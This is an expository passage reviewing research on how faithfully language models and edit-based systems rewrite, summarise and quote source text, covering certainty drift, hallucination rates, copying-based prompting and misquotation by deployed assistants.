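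*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate label for summaries that are faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. In one example, an article reports good evidence that cannabis relieves chronic pain and some other symptoms, but "limited or no convincing evidence that it works" for conditions such as depression. The summary repeats this phrase without naming the conditions, so the phrase can seem to apply to medical cannabis in general.

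Linguists labelled 131 of 770 summary sentences about meetings as ambiguous, and 34% of these had missing or mixed-up context. Removing the ambiguous sentences from the test brought automatic judgements closer to human ones, so some apparent mistakes in the automatic judgements may come from sentences with two readings.

### Repairing text taken out of context

Zhang, Wan and Bansal wrote a simple program that repairs unclear references by replacing a pronoun flagged by ExtEval with the first mention of the right person or thing in the source. Annotators had found about 60 cases of incorrect coreference. ExtEval correctly flagged 28 of them, and the program fixed 16, roughly a quarter of the total.

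*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general repair, which is to rewrite a sentence so that it keeps its meaning out of context. The rewrite can replace pronouns, complete names, remove words such as "therefore" and add a missing phrase. For example, "Their best result thus far" becomes "The Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup". A system can do this before it selects sentences, so that each one is safe to extract.

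Choi and colleagues asked people to make more than 11,000 Wikipedia sentences understandable without their surrounding text. About 31% needed no change, 60% needed an edit, and 9% were too dependent on their context to fix. News and fiction were considerably harder in a pilot study. Two of the researchers also compared rewrites of 100 sentences and judged 67.5% of their best model's rewrites to be correct and complete, compared with 78.5% of those written by people.

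This repair also brings back some of the risk that copying avoids, because the model writes the whole sentence from scratch. *Concise Answers to Complex Questions* tested a similar model on answers from outside Wikipedia and found that 8 of the 50 edits checked had changed the meaning. A program that only substitutes a name would limit any error to that name.

The same study measured what the rewriting did for readers. The summaries consisted of sentences that people had selected from long answers, and the model rewrote the opening sentence where necessary. On the 63 summaries that it changed, the results were:

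| Judgement | Copied sentences | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 83.6% | 93.7% |
| Fully answers the question | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Faithful to the main idea | 83.1% | 84.1% |

The rewriting made the summaries easier to read and more useful, but barely changed their faithfulness. Judges only had to decide whether a summary captured the main idea, so they may have overlooked unclear pronouns before and after the rewriting. Across all 175 answers, the summaries GPT-3 wrote from scratch were about as faithful (85.3%) as the copied ones (84.0%).

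Copying the sentences around an extracted sentence can supply missing context without any rewriting. The researchers examined 60 fluent summaries that were inadequate or unfaithful and concluded that about 60% needed a few more sentences from the original answer. The good result for copying the first three sentences of a news article also favours keeping sentences together, though neither finding comes from a direct test of adding neighbouring sentences to an extract.

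A system can also show the passage in its original paragraph, with the relevant words highlighted. This preserves the most context, but readers may not want it. Choi and colleagues asked people to compare answers to 150 questions while imagining they were reading on a small screen, such as a phone. Participants preferred a sentence rewritten by a person to the full paragraph in 850 comparisons, preferred the paragraph in 456, and had no preference in 234. They also preferred the rewritten sentence to the original sentence, by 730 to 426. The study measured preferences, so readers who chose the shorter answer may still have missed a condition stated elsewhere in the paragraph.

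## Do edit-based systems rewrite sentences more faithfully?

Malmi and colleagues found in 2019 that LaserTagger did about as well as a model writing from scratch when both were trained on millions of examples, and far better when both were trained on only a few thousand. Most of these scores measure how closely an output matches a person's version, so they are only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

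### When training examples are scarce

Like LaserTagger, the comparison model encoded the source with BERT, but it generated its output token by token. In sentence fusion, with 4.5 million training examples, 53.8% of LaserTagger's outputs matched the target exactly, compared with 53.6% of the other model's. In sentence splitting, with a million examples, the figures were 15.2% and 15.1%.

Mallinson and colleagues later reported results for smaller training sets. They added FELIX, their own edit-based system, and BERT2BERT, a stronger model that writes from scratch. The table gives the percentage of fused sentences that exactly matched the target.

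| Training examples | 2019 comparison model (from scratch) | BERT2BERT (from scratch) | LaserTagger | FELIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | 53.6 | 63.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| 450,000 | 52.8 | 54.5 | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| 45,000 | 43.7 | 42.1 | 38.5 | 45.5 |
| 4,500 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 25.7 | 36.9 |
| 450 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 17.0 |

With 45,000 examples or more, editing had no general advantage. At both 450,000 and 45,000 examples, LaserTagger trailed the two models that write from scratch. With 4,500 examples, those two models almost never produced the right sentence, while the edit-based systems still often did.

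The gap arises because a model writing from scratch has to learn to reproduce the source before any of its outputs can be right. In LaserTagger, a program does the copying, so the model only has to learn where to change something. A tagger that had learned only to choose KEEP would return the source unchanged, which is faithful to the source but useless as a rewrite, while a model writing from scratch would produce wrong words at the same stage. LaserTagger matched 5.2% of the targets exactly in sentence splitting after training on just 29 examples.

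This advantage matters less now. Current language models can already copy and edit text before task-specific training, so they don't have to learn copying from a few thousand examples.

### Fixing grammar without changing the rest

Malmi and colleagues had only 4,384 sentences for grammar correction, and they set aside a tenth of those for validation. With its list of 500 phrases, LaserTagger could train on about 40% of the rest, or roughly 1,600 sentences. It still scored 40.5 out of 100, compared with 6.9 for the model that wrote from scratch.

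The score is F0.5, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of a system's changes that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the necessary corrections that it makes:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight because a wrong correction is usually worse than a missed one. Precision (P) and recall (R) also show how much a system over-corrects. For every 100 corrections that a text needs, a system makes 100 × R/P changes in total, which gives the last two columns of this table.

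| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Changes per 100 needed | Wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same data | 6.1% | 14.1% | 6.9 | 231 | 217 |
| LaserTagger | 47.5% | 25.6% | 40.5 | 54 | 28 |
| From scratch, much more data | 70.2% | 48.0% | 64.2 | 68 | 20 |

The model writing from scratch made more than twice as many changes as the sentences needed, and nearly all of them were wrong. LaserTagger made too few changes, and about half of those were wrong. (A valid correction that differs from the human one also counts as wrong.)

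The last row shows the best system from the 2019 competition that supplied the sentences. It also wrote from scratch, but its training data included an additional 100 million artificial examples and 2 million edits from Wikipedia. It fixed nearly twice as many errors as LaserTagger and made fewer wrong changes. So training can teach a model to leave correct text alone even when its design doesn't force it to.

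Instructions seem less reliable. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 that argue for or against self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with five kinds of instruction, including one to fix only the grammar and one to make only necessary corrections.

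The study compared the revisions by using a program to turn each essay into a list of numbers representing its content, then measuring how far each revision moved those numbers. The students' revisions moved them a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps". The new reason contradicts the student's and doesn't support the conclusion. LaserTagger could not have made that swap unless "drawbacks" and "benefits" were on its list of phrases to insert, though it could have deleted "perhaps".

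The measurements are weaker evidence than the example because they can change even when a model rewords a sentence faithfully. The models had also received comments on the essays' claims and evidence, which may have prompted changes beyond grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues did not test an edit-based system on the same essays.

### Seven kinds of error

Malmi and colleagues also read the worst outputs of LaserTagger and of the model that writes from scratch on all four tasks, and sorted the errors into seven types.

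| Error | From scratch | LaserTagger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Yes | No | "fixotrophically", in a sentence about cells |
| Repeated phrases | Yes | No | "I'm your company, to serve on your company" |
| Stopping too early | Yes | Less | A summary consisting of the word "It" |
| Hallucinations | Yes | Less | 512 bytes becomes 256 bytes |
| Wrong references | Yes | Yes | A man's secret building work is credited to his daughter |
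| Misleading rephrasing | Yes | Yes | A woman who adopted a girl becomes the adopted girl |
| Lazy splitting | No | Yes | "Jesse has a son named Sahvere. And a duaghter named Jaylen." |

LaserTagger avoids invented words because it works with whole words. The other model builds words from fragments, and can join fragments that don't belong together when a word is rare. LaserTagger is also very unlikely to produce long repetitions, because it cannot copy a source phrase twice.

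LaserTagger could stop early only by deleting a long run of words at the end of the source. Its training examples did not train it to do this, and Malmi and colleagues never saw it happen.

The two models' hallucinations differed in type as well as number. LaserTagger's hallucinations were stray words that usually made a sentence ungrammatical or odd. Those from the other model could be fluent and specific, such as the change from 512 to 256 bytes, so a reader would be less likely to notice them.

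Both systems made errors with pronouns, but for different reasons. The model generating text from scratch could replace a pronoun with the wrong name. LaserTagger usually left pronouns unchanged, but it inserted some wrong ones, such as "he" for the Indian dancer Sharmistha Mukherjee.

Misleading rephrasing is the error that matters most for faithfulness, because deletion alone can cause it, as in the sentence that blamed the postal service for a plane crash. Lazy splitting, which only LaserTagger did, is mostly a stylistic fault. It splits a sentence at a sensible point but leaves one half incomplete.

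This comparison is weak evidence about how often each error occurs. Malmi and colleagues gave no counts, chose the examples by hand, and had designed one of the two systems themselves. They picked outputs with the lowest BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the expected text. Changing a number barely lowers the score, so the most dangerous errors were among the least likely to be selected.

Malmi and colleagues nevertheless rely on the comparison in their 2022 tutorial. They write that editing models have been shown to hallucinate less, and they cite only the 2019 paper for this claim.

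### Simplifying sentences

Simplification is a harder test of editing because it replaces difficult words with easier ones, so the system has to add more. Mallinson and colleagues trained FELIX and LaserTagger on 296,000 pairs of ordinary and simplified sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the systems on 359 sentences, each with eight simplified versions written by people.

The SARI score averages how closely a system matches the human versions in what it keeps, adds and deletes. The table gives the overall score, two of the score's parts, and the share of sentences each system left unchanged.

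| System | Method | SARI | Keeping | Adding | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FELIX | Editing | 38.1 | 70.4 | 3.6 | 8% |
| DMASS | From scratch | 37.0 | 65.0 | 5.2 | 6% |
| EditNTS | Editing | 34.9 | 69.2 | 3.2 | 12% |
| NTS | From scratch | 34.0 | 68.3 | 3.6 | 11% |
| DRESS | From scratch | 33.3 | 64.2 | 2.7 | 22% |
| LaserTagger | Editing | 32.3 | 60.3 | 3.0 | 21% |

FELIX was best overall and LaserTagger was worst, so the method alone did not determine quality. LaserTagger also had the lowest score for keeping the right words, although it left a fifth of the sentences unchanged. A system that can copy perfectly may still delete words that people would keep. All six systems were poor at adding words.

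These scores don't measure faithfulness. If a system adds an easier synonym that none of the eight people used, SARI penalises it in the same way as an invented date. Deleting "not" lowers the score very little, because it is only one word.

### When "may" becomes "is"

Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds while leaving every name and number intact. In an example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. When asked to paraphrase the sentence, Qwen3 8B presented the disease as the cause.

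Five language models rewrote single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its source expressed more certainty, without being told which was the source. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38% to 64% |
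| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44% to 75% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24% to 38% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 13% to 27% |

Most models raised the certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences. The problem persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of the news rewrites and 27% of the radiology paraphrases, and GPT-5.4 in 46% and 19%.

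Judgements of certainty are subjective, and the 129 people who checked a sample of the pairs often disagreed with each other. GPT-5.4 mini's judgements matched their average somewhat better than a typical individual's did. The percentages also count every change, including a slightly stronger verb. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) proposes a finer measure for clinical text, which counts uncertain diagnoses that become definite separately from those that only move closer to certainty, become more hedged or disappear.

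Belem and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the changes. They first had the models always pick the most probable next token, instead of choosing partly at random. This made the problem worse, mainly because the models raised certainty more often. The result suggests that confident wording is often the most likely continuation, even when the source is cautious.

Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty helped more. With all three instructions, the average share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% for scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often.

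Repeated rewriting can make more sentences overly certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Copying "may" from one version to the next preserves the word, although a system can still delete it. Belem and colleagues tested only models that write the whole sentence, so their results measure the risk but not how much editing would reduce it.

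Nnamdi and colleagues call this kind of loss "epistemic erosion" and describe it as a class of error beyond hallucination. Kaliutau (2026) reports in *Same Change, Different Meaning* that they showed it affects clinical, legal and scientific texts. If hallucination is defined as unsupported content, added certainty is a hallucination, because a source that says a drug may help does not support the claim that it helps. Lost certainty is closer to an omission, since a source that says the drug helps also supports the weaker claim that it may.

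### Changes are harder to spot in a full rewrite

Another advantage of a system that changes only a few words is that someone can check those words. Kaliutau tested whether a full rewrite makes a changed claim harder for automatic checkers to catch. He took 80 passages and changed one expression in each, such as "some streams" to "all streams". He compared a version where everything else stayed the same with one where a language model reworded all the other sentences but kept the altered one word for word.

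Four models then judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. They should have rejected both. The table shows how often they approved them, and how often they approved the reworded version after receiving a short checklist that mentioned qualifications, frequency and certainty.

| Judge | One change only | Everything else reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
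| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

All four judges missed the change more often when the rest of the passage had also changed. Sometimes they identified the change but still approved it. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Flash called changing "often" to "always" minor, although it had rejected the same change when the rest of the passage was untouched.

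The checklist helped a lot, but it may also make judges too strict. The only acceptable version the judges were given was the original passage with a new heading, so a judge that rejected every paraphrase would have done just as well.

The rewrites are further evidence of drift. The model that produced them had instructions to keep every fact and qualification, but Kaliutau reviewed 24 of them and found that 20 contained a possible change of meaning besides the planted one.

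### Editing from correct templates

If editing is faithful because it keeps most of its starting text, its output should be only as accurate as that text. One way to test this is to start from sentences that are correct but clumsy. Kasner and Dušek (2020) did this in *Data-to-Text Generation with Iterative Text Editing*, for the task of describing a set of facts from a database.

Each fact has three parts, such as a person, the relation "place of birth" and a city. A program inserts the names into a ready-made template, which gives a sentence like "Albert Jennings Fountain died in New Mexico Territory." The system then adds the facts one at a time:

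1. The program fills in a template for the next fact and puts the new sentence after the existing text.
2. LaserTagger, with a list of only 100 phrases, proposes up to ten ways to fuse them.
3. The program discards every proposal in which a name or value from the data is missing.
4. GPT-2, an early language model, picks the most fluent of the rest. If none are left, the two texts stay side by side without fusion.

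In this example, the second fact is that Fountain was born in New York City. LaserTagger made the birth the main statement and moved the death into a clause beginning with "who".

Kasner and Dušek report that this method guarantees zero errors in names and values, because the program copies them from the data and restores the unfused text if one goes missing. Errors of meaning still occurred, for example when LaserTagger deleted a verb. Kasner and Dušek did not count these errors, and the check in step 3 cannot catch them because it only covers names and values.

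The templates could also introduce errors. For the relation "country", one template describes a place in a country and another describes a dish found there. If the program chose the wrong one, the starting sentence would be false, and nothing would lead LaserTagger to correct it. Kasner and Dušek used GPT-2 to choose the template that sounded most natural with the names filled in.

The system gained accuracy but lost fluency. It left the texts unfused in 28% of steps on a collection of encyclopedia facts and in 54% on restaurant descriptions. On the encyclopedia facts, its BLEU score was 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the templates alone and 0.57 for T5, which wrote the whole description from scratch. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human writer's, so the gap does not mean that T5 was more accurate.

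### Editing from a faulty draft

Machine translation is the opposite test, because the starting text already contains mistakes. Mallinson and colleagues gave several systems an English text from a computing document and a German machine translation of it to improve. They measured the translation error rate, which is the number of edits needed to turn the output into a human translation, as a percentage of that translation's length. A lower rate is better.

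| System | Error rate | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft left as it was | 24.5 | |
| LaserTagger | 24.3 | −1% |
| FELIX with a fixed phrase list | 22.5 | −8% |
| Ordinary model writing from scratch | 22.1 | −10% |
| Levenshtein Transformer | 21.9 | −11% |
| FELIX | 21.9 | −11% |
| FELIX without reordering | 29.1 | +19% |
| Best system designed for this task | 18.1 | −26% |

LaserTagger left almost all of the draft's errors in place. It can replace a misspelt or mistranslated word only if the right one is on its list.

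FELIX can insert any word, but it removed only about a tenth of the errors, roughly the same as the model writing from scratch. Without reordering, it made the draft worse because it had to insert far more of the text, and each insertion could introduce an error. For every system in the table, some of the counted errors may be good translations that differ from the human one.

In this task, faithfulness to the draft can conflict with faithfulness to the English original. A system that keeps most of the draft also keeps its mistranslations, and it can remove them only if it compares the German with the English and finds the errors. The same applies when a system edits a summary or an answer that another model wrote, because it treats an unsupported date like any other word it can keep or delete.

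## Does quoting reduce hallucination when a model answers from supplied documents?

An answer is usually much shorter than the documents behind it, so a question-answering system cannot keep most of its source as an editing system does, but it can build the answer from quotations. In experiments by Long and colleagues, quoting made four models more faithful by most measures, although short linking phrases between the quotations seemed to bring errors back. AI assistants that generated quotations from news articles often got them wrong, but a program can prevent these errors by inserting the stored text into the answer.

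### When a document contradicts what the model learned

In May 2025, Google's Gemini described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a future possibility, although it cited a White House page with the correct information. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of four assistants by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. A likely cause is that most of Gemini's training text was written before the election.

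Copying from the document can prevent such mistakes. Suppose an article contains the sentence "Leo XIV is the current pope." A model that phrases the answer itself may begin with "The current pope is" and continue with "Francis", because that name followed those words in years of training text. If the model copies the sentence instead, it begins with "Leo XIV" and doesn't have to predict a name after "The current pope is". Three of the four assistants in the EBU study named Francis as pope in late May 2025, a month after his death.

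Long and colleagues also expect that once a model has started copying from the document, induction heads will make it more likely to continue. A model that mostly uses the document's words has fewer chances to add facts it learned in training. This reasoning is plausible, but copying does not guarantee a faithful answer. The LaserTagger sentence that blamed the postal service for a plane crash contained only source words.

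### A correlation across six models

Long and colleagues began with 839 questions from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked the unsupported words. Each question had supporting text and answers from six models. The models with higher copy coverage and density had fewer hallucinated words.

This comparison cannot show that copying caused the difference. Six models are a small sample, and a more capable model might both quote more and invent less. Part of the correlation is also nearly automatic, because annotators rarely mark a copied word as unsupported. An answer with more copied words therefore has fewer words for them to mark, even though the words the model adds between quotations could be just as unreliable as before.

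### Three ways to prompt for quotations

A better test is to have the same model answer the same questions with different amounts of copying. Long and colleagues wrote three sets of prompts for this:

- Reordering: the model extracts every complete sentence that could help answer the question, and a program checks the sentences against the document. The model then returns only their numbers, in a sensible order.
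- Linking: the model starts from the same kind of extracted sentences but writes transitions of up to 15 words between them. It can also add an introduction and a conclusion.
- Revising: the model writes an answer with as much copied text as possible, then gets suggestions from a second model call that acts as a reviewer. This continues for up to five rounds, or until the answer reaches a target for copying.

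Reordering is mostly copying by reference, but the model retypes the sentences when it extracts them. The program accepts a sentence that is 95% similar to the original, so the model could probably drop a "not" from a long sentence without the program rejecting it.

The revising method measures copying with a score that combines coverage and density:

copying score = 0.6 × coverage + min(density^0.25 / 4, 0.4)

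The target is 0.99, which requires coverage of at least 98% and density of about 6. The rearranged clinic sentence, which wrongly puts the burst pipe after the move, scores 0.989, just below the target. The edited sentence with "because" scores 0.90. The reviewer also checks for unsupported facts, but the copying score alone determines whether the process stops early.

The researchers compared these methods with two ordinary prompts. In one, they told the model to answer strictly from the document, and in the other they also asked for citation numbers after its sentences. They tested four models on RAGTruth, on medical questions from PubMedQA, and on FaithEval, which pairs questions with deliberately false documents.

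Each cell of the table gives two results. The first is the average of two automatic faithfulness scores, AlignScore and MiniCheck, out of 100. The second is a chess-style rating from a tournament in which a language model, Qwen3-32B, compared pairs of answers and chose the one with fewer hallucinations. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek V3 |
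|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 77.6 / 1493 | 70.7 / 1536 | 72.5 / 1502 | 71.9 / 1477 |
| With citation numbers | 60.5 / 1424 | 77.4 / 1485 | 81.6 / 1443 | 74.6 / 1477 |
| Reordering | 87.7 / 1509 | 91.4 / 1542 | 91.7 / 1557 | 91.0 / 1573 |
| Linking | 89.3 / 1528 | 82.0 / 1387 | 86.8 / 1449 | 80.5 / 1390 |
| Revising | 87.3 / 1546 | 88.7 / 1550 | 90.5 / 1550 | 88.9 / 1583 |

Reordering and revising beat both ordinary prompts on both measures with every model. Linking also beat the ordinary prompts on the faithfulness scores, but it came last in the tournament with Llama and DeepSeek, and second to last with Qwen. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the 183-point gap between reordering and linking with DeepSeek means a reordered answer would beat a linked one in about 74% of direct comparisons.

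The joins between quotes are the likely reason. The tournament covered two kinds of hallucination. Twisted claims change a number, date, subject or conclusion, and causal claims connect unrelated parts of the document. With the three models that did badly, linking was rated lower for causal claims than for twisted ones (with Llama, 1355 compared with 1418). Suppose a document says "The clinic moved to Harbour Street in March" and "Patient numbers fell in April." Joining these sentences with "As a result" reads smoothly but adds a claim that the document does not make.

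Automatic scoring can easily miss such an error, because most of the answer is still copied and copied text tends to score well. However, Long and colleagues did not examine the joins, and linking came second in the tournament with Mistral.

The results for revising are harder to attribute to copying, because a reviewer who looks for unsupported facts might improve any answer. Reordering is better evidence because it has no reviewer, but it also makes the model find the relevant sentences first, which could help by itself. With all four models, reordering produced less fluent answers than revising, where fluency was measured by how predictable the text was to an older language model. The ratings average 1,500 by design, so they rank the methods but don't measure how often any of them hallucinated.

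### Training a model to prefer quoted answers

Long and colleagues then used answers like these to train small models, which they call CopyPasteLLM. For each of 365 questions with a document, DeepSeek V3 wrote six answers: three using the quoting methods, two using the ordinary prompts, and one without the document. Automatic checks removed weak answers, and a tournament picked the best of the rest. Pairing the winner with the other answers gave about five comparisons per question.

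When the researchers knew the correct choice, they added it to the end of the winning answer and added wrong choices to the other quoted answers. For a question with a false document, the "correct" choice was the one the document supported.

The training method, direct preference optimization, reduces this quantity for each pair:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

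Here x is the question and document, y₊ is the preferred answer, and y₋ is the rejected one. π₀ is the probability under the original model, π is the probability under the model in training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the difference counts, and was 0.3 here. Before training, the two models are identical and L is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, L falls to 0.51.

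The table compares CopyPasteLLM with Context-DPO, which was trained on 18,000 examples and was the strongest alternative for two of the three models tested. Every test here uses documents that contain false information. ConFiQA contains questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database, with one or more of those facts changed in the documents. Each figure is the percentage of questions for which the model chose the document's answer.

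| Test | Llama 3 8B: Context-DPO | Llama 3 8B: CopyPasteLLM | Mistral 7B: Context-DPO | Mistral 7B: CopyPasteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | 80.2 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 89.3 |
| ConFiQA, one step | 88.9 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| ConFiQA, several steps, one false | 88.4 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 80.8 |
| ConFiQA, several steps, all false | 92.1 | 86.8 | 80.4 | 82.5 |

CopyPasteLLM's large gain on FaithEval may partly reflect its training data, since 241 of its 365 training questions came from that collection. The researchers tested it on the other 759 questions, which were new to it but very similar to those it had trained on. Context-DPO had a similar advantage on ConFiQA, and with Llama 3 8B, each method did better on the collection it had trained on. CopyPasteLLM's results on ConFiQA are therefore better evidence that its training carries over to new material. With Mistral, it roughly matched a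 method trained on that collection.

The test prompt also told the models to output a single letter for the chosen option, so 92.8% measures how often the model chose the answer the document supports. The quoting took place only in the training examples. When the models explained their reasoning on FaithEval, 37.2% of CopyPasteLLM's responses contained the expected answer, almost the same as Context-DPO's 36.7%. The expected answers are long, however, which makes an exact match difficult.

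Long and colleagues repeated the training with parts removed and tested the resulting models on ConFiQA. Removing the quoted answers lowered accuracy, so the copied text did help. But removing the added choices often lowered accuracy almost to that of the untrained model. The model seems to need training in committing to the document's answer as well as examples of quoting from it.

The researchers also compared the tokens each model favoured with and without the document. CopyPasteLLM relied more on the document's words than its base model did, and from an earlier point in the response. Training had hardly changed its internal representations of the document but had shifted those of its own knowledge. The researchers infer that training lowered the model's confidence in its own knowledge rather than improving how it processes the document. This evidence is indirect because it rests on overlaps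 in plots of the models' internal states.

A model can copy heavily and still answer poorly. CoCoLex, another method in the comparison, copied more than CopyPasteLLM, with a coverage of 0.99 compared with 0.84 and a density of about 50 compared with 10. But with Llama 3 8B, only 17.9% of CoCoLex's responses on FaithEval contained the expected answer. Long and colleagues suspect that CoCoLex reproduces long stretches of the document without selecting the relevant part.

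### Should a model repeat a false document?

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) built its false documents from 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. One document might support the claim that wood is magnetic. The tested models were told to use only the document, so the answer scored as correct is "magnetic".

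GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a document. With the false document, it gave the document's answer only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a subset of the questions. Some much smaller models did better, including Mistral 7B with 73.8%. A model that knows less science has less knowledge that conflicts with the document, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to its documents.

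FaithEval measures only whether answers are faithful to the supplied documents, so a model must repeat any falsehoods in them to get a perfect score. Whether that is desirable depends on the documents. A company whose assistant answers from this month's price list wants it to give the listed price, even if the price was different when the model was trained. But an assistant that answers from web pages needs some way to reject bad ones. In the EBU study, Microsoft's Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Quoting that article exactly would have been just as misleading.

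CopyPasteLLM also improved on accurate documents. On PubMedQA and the unaltered version of ConFiQA, training raised average accuracy from 90.3% to 95.7%. The gain depended on how clearly the document gave the answer. On medical questions where two experts readily agreed, Llama 3 8B improved from 75% to 87%. Where the experts initially disagreed, it improved only from 49% to 51%, and Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse. An unclear document may contain no passage that settles the question.

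Some documents do not contain the answer. Ming and colleagues removed the supporting evidence from about 2,400 documents and instructed models to answer "unknown" when the evidence was missing. Phi-3-medium, a 2024 model, answered 76% of questions correctly with the original documents but answered "unknown" for only 7% with the altered ones. Long and colleagues did not run this test, and they acknowledge that their method assumes the document has enough information to answer the question. A model trained to quote might pick the closest passage instead of indicating that none fits.

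Documents can also contradict each other, and quoting only one of them hides the disagreement. Ming and colleagues tried telling models to answer "conflict" when this happened. This instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary documents from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

### Quotations that assistants typed

The BBC checked quotations that deployed AI assistants attributed to its articles. In the study, published in February 2025, 13% of these quotations were altered or missing from the cited article, Nieman Lab reported.

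The larger EBU study followed in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked whether each quotation matched the cited source and named the right speaker. Of the 1,053 responses that contained a quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

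The two studies cannot show whether quotations became more accurate, because the BBC counted quotations and the EBU counted responses, which can contain several quotations. Both also describe old systems, since the EBU collected its responses in May and June 2025. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

The EBU's examples include several kinds of error:

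| Error | Example | Would inserting the source passage prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | A description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", absent from the cited article | Yes |
| Changed wording | A union leader's "savage pay cuts" became "drastic pay reductions" | Yes |
| Changed meaning | EU membership criteria that "are not up for negotiation" became criteria that "remain unmet" | Yes |
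| Wrong speaker | A Ukrainian minister's words attributed to President Zelensky | No, because the model still writes the name |

The pay quotation resembles the small copying errors seen in tests of retyping, but on a larger scale. Perplexity kept the £8,000 figure and replaced much of the wording with synonyms, as a model might when it paraphrases a sentence and then adds quotation marks. Other errors may have nothing to do with retyping. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had called them "a very stupid thing to do", and several outlets had used the word "stupid" in their own descriptions of the trade war. The model may have combined reports or relied on its training.

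### Quotations that a program inserts

A program can catch altered quotations by searching the document for the exact words the model typed. It can then delete any quotation it doesn't find or send it back to the model. This works only if the program requires an exact match, rather than the 95% similarity that Long and colleagues accepted.

When a model quotes by reference, software copies the passage, so the model doesn't have to write it out. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that one such system, Deterministic Quoting, takes elaborate prompts and complex code to build. Companies now offer ready-made versions. Anthropic's Citations feature divides a document into sentences or uses blocks of text that the developer has marked, and each citation covers one or more of these units. Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as model output because the model hasn't written it.

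According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the feature cannot cite a document or location that nobody supplied. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation also guaranteed valid pointers. These guarantees rule out invented and altered quotations, the first three errors in the table. Quoting whole sentences also prevents the model from dropping words such as "in no way" from the middle of a sentence, but the quotation can still leave out a condition in the next sentence.

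The guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the answer. In its current documentation, Anthropic tells developers who extract data from a document to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the feature ensures neither. If a prompt asks for only structured data, the response may have few or no citations. The model also writes the values itself. In Anthropic's example, it writes "green" as the colour of the grass, and the software attaches the sentence "The grass is green." If the model wrote "blue" instead, the attached sentence would still be an exact quotation.

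### When an exact quotation does not support the claim

Suppose an assistant writes that a drug lowers blood pressure and is safe in pregnancy, then quotes a trial: "The drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg." The quotation is exact and relevant, but it supports only the claim about blood pressure. A program that checks quotations would accept it, and readers could take the quotation as support for the safety claim too.

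*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures how often this kind of mismatch occurs in medical answers. It considers only claims with at least one quotation that passed an exact-match check. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether the quotations supported each claim by a strict and a lenient standard. The table gives the percentage of claims judged to be supported.

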